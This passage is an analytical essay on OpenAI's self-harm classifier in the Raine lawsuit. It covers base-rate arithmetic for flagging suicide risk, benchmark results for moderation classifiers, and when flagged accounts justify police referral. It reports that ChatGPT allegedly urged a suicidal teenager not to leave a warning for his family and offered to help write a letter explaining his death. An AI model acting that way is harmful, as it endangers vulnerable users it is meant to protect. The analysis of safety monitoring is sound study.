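The classifier measures only whether the messages concerned self-harm, and someone has to read them to confirm that they did. Several of the messages the lawyers quote are unmistakably about self-harm. The lawyers also cite OpenAI documentation that puts the endpoint's accuracy on self-harm at up to 99.8%. But if only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, as OpenAI estimates, a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.95% accurate.

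Whether Adam was at risk depends on his history and state of mind, but a classifier's score measures only the text. His parents and OpenAI largely agree that he was at risk. His parents describe several suicide attempts, and OpenAI's defence relies on his having been at risk for years. Other cases will be less clear, and even Adam once told ChatGPT that he was "building a character". That claim to be writing fiction could have hidden his distress from anyone who read only that message.

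**What OpenAI knew.** A computer can score a message without anyone knowing. To show that OpenAI knew, the family would need internal records of when the system scored Adam's messages, whether the scores triggered an alert, and whether anyone read it. The complaint says that OpenAI's systems tracked him in real time, but its account of the flags doesn't explain how the lawyers got the scores. The same figures were in the original complaint of August 2025, which Hendrix (2025) quotes in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. OpenAI hadn't yet answered the suit, so the figures probably didn't come from documents it had to hand over. The lawyers may have run Adam's chats through the public endpoint after his death. If so, the scores show how OpenAI's classifier rates the messages, but not what the company had on file in April.

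It is easier to argue that OpenAI could have known. The lawyers say that the company was able to analyse whole conversations, and that doing so "would have revealed textbook warning signs", including isolation, research into methods and a timeline. This is plausible, but they chose those signs after they knew the outcome. A fairer test would be to run the same analysis on a random sample of accounts and count how many it flagged. If it flagged Adam and very few people who were safe, OpenAI could have found him in time. OpenAI disputes a similar claim in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

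What OpenAI's staff knew matters more to some of the Raines' claims than to others. The family alleges negligence, but also strict product liability, arguing that ChatGPT was defective because it didn't perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes this as a familiar doctrine applied to a new situation. Such a defect depends on how ChatGPT behaved, regardless of what the staff knew.

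The flags are weakest as evidence of whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death, because a reply that gives a helpline number and a reply that encourages suicide can each add one to the count. The replies themselves are much better evidence. In one that the lawyers quote, Adam wanted to leave something out for his family to find so that they would stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. In another, it offered to help him write a letter to his parents explaining his death. OpenAI counts 100 times that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help, but good advice in those replies doesn't cancel out terrible advice in others.

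Experts may disagree about less extreme replies. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

Even a plainly harmful reply doesn't prove that Adam would have lived without it. The lawyers point out that his use and the number of messages with self-harm language rose about tenfold after OpenAI loosened its rules on the subject in February 2025. The looser rules may have led him to use ChatGPT more, but he may also have used it more because he was getting worse for other reasons. Comparing many users before and after the change would help separate these explanations, but it couldn't establish what caused Adam's death.

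### One flag among a million users

Finding someone like Adam in time is difficult because so few users are in his position. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the 0.15% of weekly users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Here are the results for a million users:

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of planning or intent | 1,500 | 1,350 |
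| No such signs | 998,500 | 9,985 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

Of the 11,335 flags, 1,350 are correct, or about 12%. This is the same base-rate effect as before, in a much rarer group. For half its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one user in 740. A correct flag means the user has shown explicit signs, not that they will attempt suicide.

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its estimates, comparing the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It also warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. About 21% of the detector's flags would be correct if the true share were 0.3% of users, but only 4% if it were 0.05%.

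A second flag on the same person should make us more confident, but how much more depends on why the detector makes mistakes. Suppose it runs again in each of the next two weeks, and the same 1,500 users still show signs. If its errors are independent from week to week, hardly anyone will get a false flag twice. But some people, such as a novelist, a psychiatric nurse or someone whose brother killed himself, have lasting reasons to write about suicide. Suppose half of the 9,985 false flags are on people like these, whom the detector flags every week.

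| Weeks flagged in a row | Share truly showing signs, if errors are independent | Share, if half of the false flags recur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 92% | 19% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 18% |

In the last column, the second flag helps a little in identifying real cases, and the third doesn't help at all. The detector misses a tenth of the real cases each week but flags the novelist every week, so she and others like her make up a growing share of the people it has flagged every time.

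A reviewer learns more from a different kind of evidence than from another flag of the same kind. A novelist may mention suicide every week, but she is unlikely to say that she tried to kill herself last night, or to name a date for her own death. Adam's messages included both. Reading a dozen of his flagged messages would therefore tell a reviewer more than knowing that there were 377.

The number of flags also depends on how much someone writes. At 2,100 messages a week, a false-positive rate of 1% per message would by itself produce about 21 flags a week, as many as the complaint reports for April. The real rate on homework questions is presumably much lower, but a reviewer who has only the count can't rule out that all the flags are false positives.

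ChatGPT now carries "safety summaries" from one conversation to the next. These could help by preserving earlier warnings, but they could also make errors less independent. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes. If a summary wrongly described the novelist as suicidal, ChatGPT might treat her next question about medicines as a further warning sign, even though it would only be repeating the first mistake.

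### When people talk about distress

The calculation above assumed that the detector finds 90% of the people it should. Tests on conversations about mental health suggest that recall varies greatly depending on what the tester counts as harmful.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three classifiers on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions, 154 of high quality and 104 of low quality. Two of the researchers labelled the transcripts by OpenAI's categories. The team also measured how many harmful counsellor responses each classifier caught:

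| Classifier | Flag rate | Recall on harmful counsellor responses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | 2% | 0.09 |
| ShieldGemma | 1% | 0.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28% | 0.34 |

These recall figures measure how often classifiers caught counsellors being dismissive, aggressive or otherwise inappropriate, so they don't show how often a classifier would miss a suicidal client. OpenAI's endpoint has no category for bad counselling, which probably explains much of its low recall. The figures match 3, 1 and 12 out of 35, so they may be based on as few as 35 harmful responses.

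Llama Guard's higher recall isn't a sign of better judgement. About 90% of its flags came from a category for specialised medical, legal or financial advice, and counsellors give advice all the time. The published accuracy figures imply that it flagged about 33% of the acceptable responses too, so it did hardly better than chance. (The overall flag rate of 28% must come from a different count, since it is lower than both.)

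The low flag rates of the other two classifiers help people who want to discuss painful subjects without interruption, but they also mean that a history with few flags is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Some of the flags that did occur weren't worrying. In one flagged transcript, an angry client tells the counsellor about pushing her sister out of the way.

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested how well classifiers recognise a person in distress. They compared a filter built by Verily, a health-technology company, with OpenAI's endpoint and a guard model from NVIDIA. One test used 1,800 simulated messages created by Verily, half of them about a crisis. The other used 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset, chosen for their relevance to suicide and self-harm.

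| Classifier | Recall, Verily's data | False-positive rate, Verily's data | Recall, NVIDIA's data | False-positive rate, NVIDIA's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

Eight of the nine authors work for Verily and own shares in it, and the company made both the winning filter and the first set of messages. That set also suits Verily's filter. Its crises include neglect and psychosis, which OpenAI's endpoint has no categories for, and its harmless messages cover topics such as appointments and insurance, which are easy to tell from a crisis. On NVIDIA's data, the filter's lead over OpenAI's endpoint in recall shrinks from 57 percentage points to 10, and the filter has the most false alarms. NVIDIA's guard may have had an advantage there, because it had trained on some of the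 messages.

Nelson and colleagues calculate that if 2% of messages were about a crisis, Verily's filter would have a precision of 72% and OpenAI's endpoint 90%, using the rates from Verily's data. With the rates from NVIDIA's data, precision would be only 12% to 15% for all three classifiers. They conclude that people need to check alerts from Verily's filter. They tested only single messages, so the results don't show how any of these tools would handle months of conversation like Adam's.

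OpenAI's endpoint has a recall of 9% for bad counselling, 42% for Verily's broad mix of crises and 88% for NVIDIA's messages about suicide and self-harm. The earlier calculation assumed a recall of 90%, which is close to the best of these, and a false-positive rate of 1%, which is much lower than the 10% on NVIDIA's data. If a detector had the NVIDIA rates on users' messages, about 1% of its flags would be right instead of 12%. That 1% is probably too low for ordinary traffic, because most people's messages are much easier to classify than harmless messages about mental health.

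Some conversations may contain nothing for these tools to flag. KQED interviewed a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, died after using ChatGPT. The father said that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and that the chats made his son believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. If he is right, the harm was gradual, and a classifier would not be expected to flag a word like "flourishing".

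### Flagging an account and telling the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, 2026). In seven lawsuits, families of those killed and injured allege that the attacker's ChatGPT account had earlier been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", and that OpenAI was negligent because it didn't tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026).

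If the allegation is correct, the classifier or the people checking its results found the account. The dispute is then about what OpenAI should have done next, and that decision needs a different standard from the one for flagging.

A flag only has to be worth the time someone spends reading the conversation, so the cut-off can be low and most flags can be wrong. But telling the police can lead officers to question, search or arrest someone. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its reviewers could refer a case if they found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". A higher cut-off can't replace that judgement, because the score doesn't measure whether a threat is imminent. A reviewer has to look for signs such as a date or access to weapons.

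A company that reports only imminent threats may miss people who are planning an attack months ahead. In an invented example, reviewers find 1,000 accounts that seem to discuss a real attack, and two of the owners will go on to commit one. Fifty of the accounts, including one of the two attackers', contain signs that the attack is imminent. If the company reports only those 50, the police look into 49 harmless people and have a chance to stop one attack. Reporting the other 950 would give the police a chance to stop the second attack, but they would also look into 949 more harmless people.

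By the cost rule, reporting the 950 is right only if missing the attack is more than 949 times as bad as wrongly reporting someone. A mass shooting could easily be that much worse than a short visit from an officer, but this is less clear if a false report leads to an armed raid. The comparison should also count only the harm that a report would have prevented, which is less if the police could have done little with the information. A low probability of violence therefore does not by itself justify staying silent.

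Suicide risk calls for different actions, with different standards. A detector whose flags are right 12% of the time would be good enough for showing a helpline number, since about seven people would get it unnecessarily for each person who needed it, but far too inaccurate for sending the police to people's homes. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Under that policy, even a score of 100% on all of Adam's messages would not have led to a call to the police. The company said it was considering other steps, such as letting users choose a contact for ChatGPT to alert in severe cases.

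After an attack, an earlier flag is easy to read as a clear warning. To judge OpenAI's decision on Tumbler Ridge fairly, an investigator would need the flagged messages, the reviewers' reasons and the standard they applied. It would also help to know how many other accounts had similar flags, and what their owners went on to do. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, but the company is challenging the order, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).
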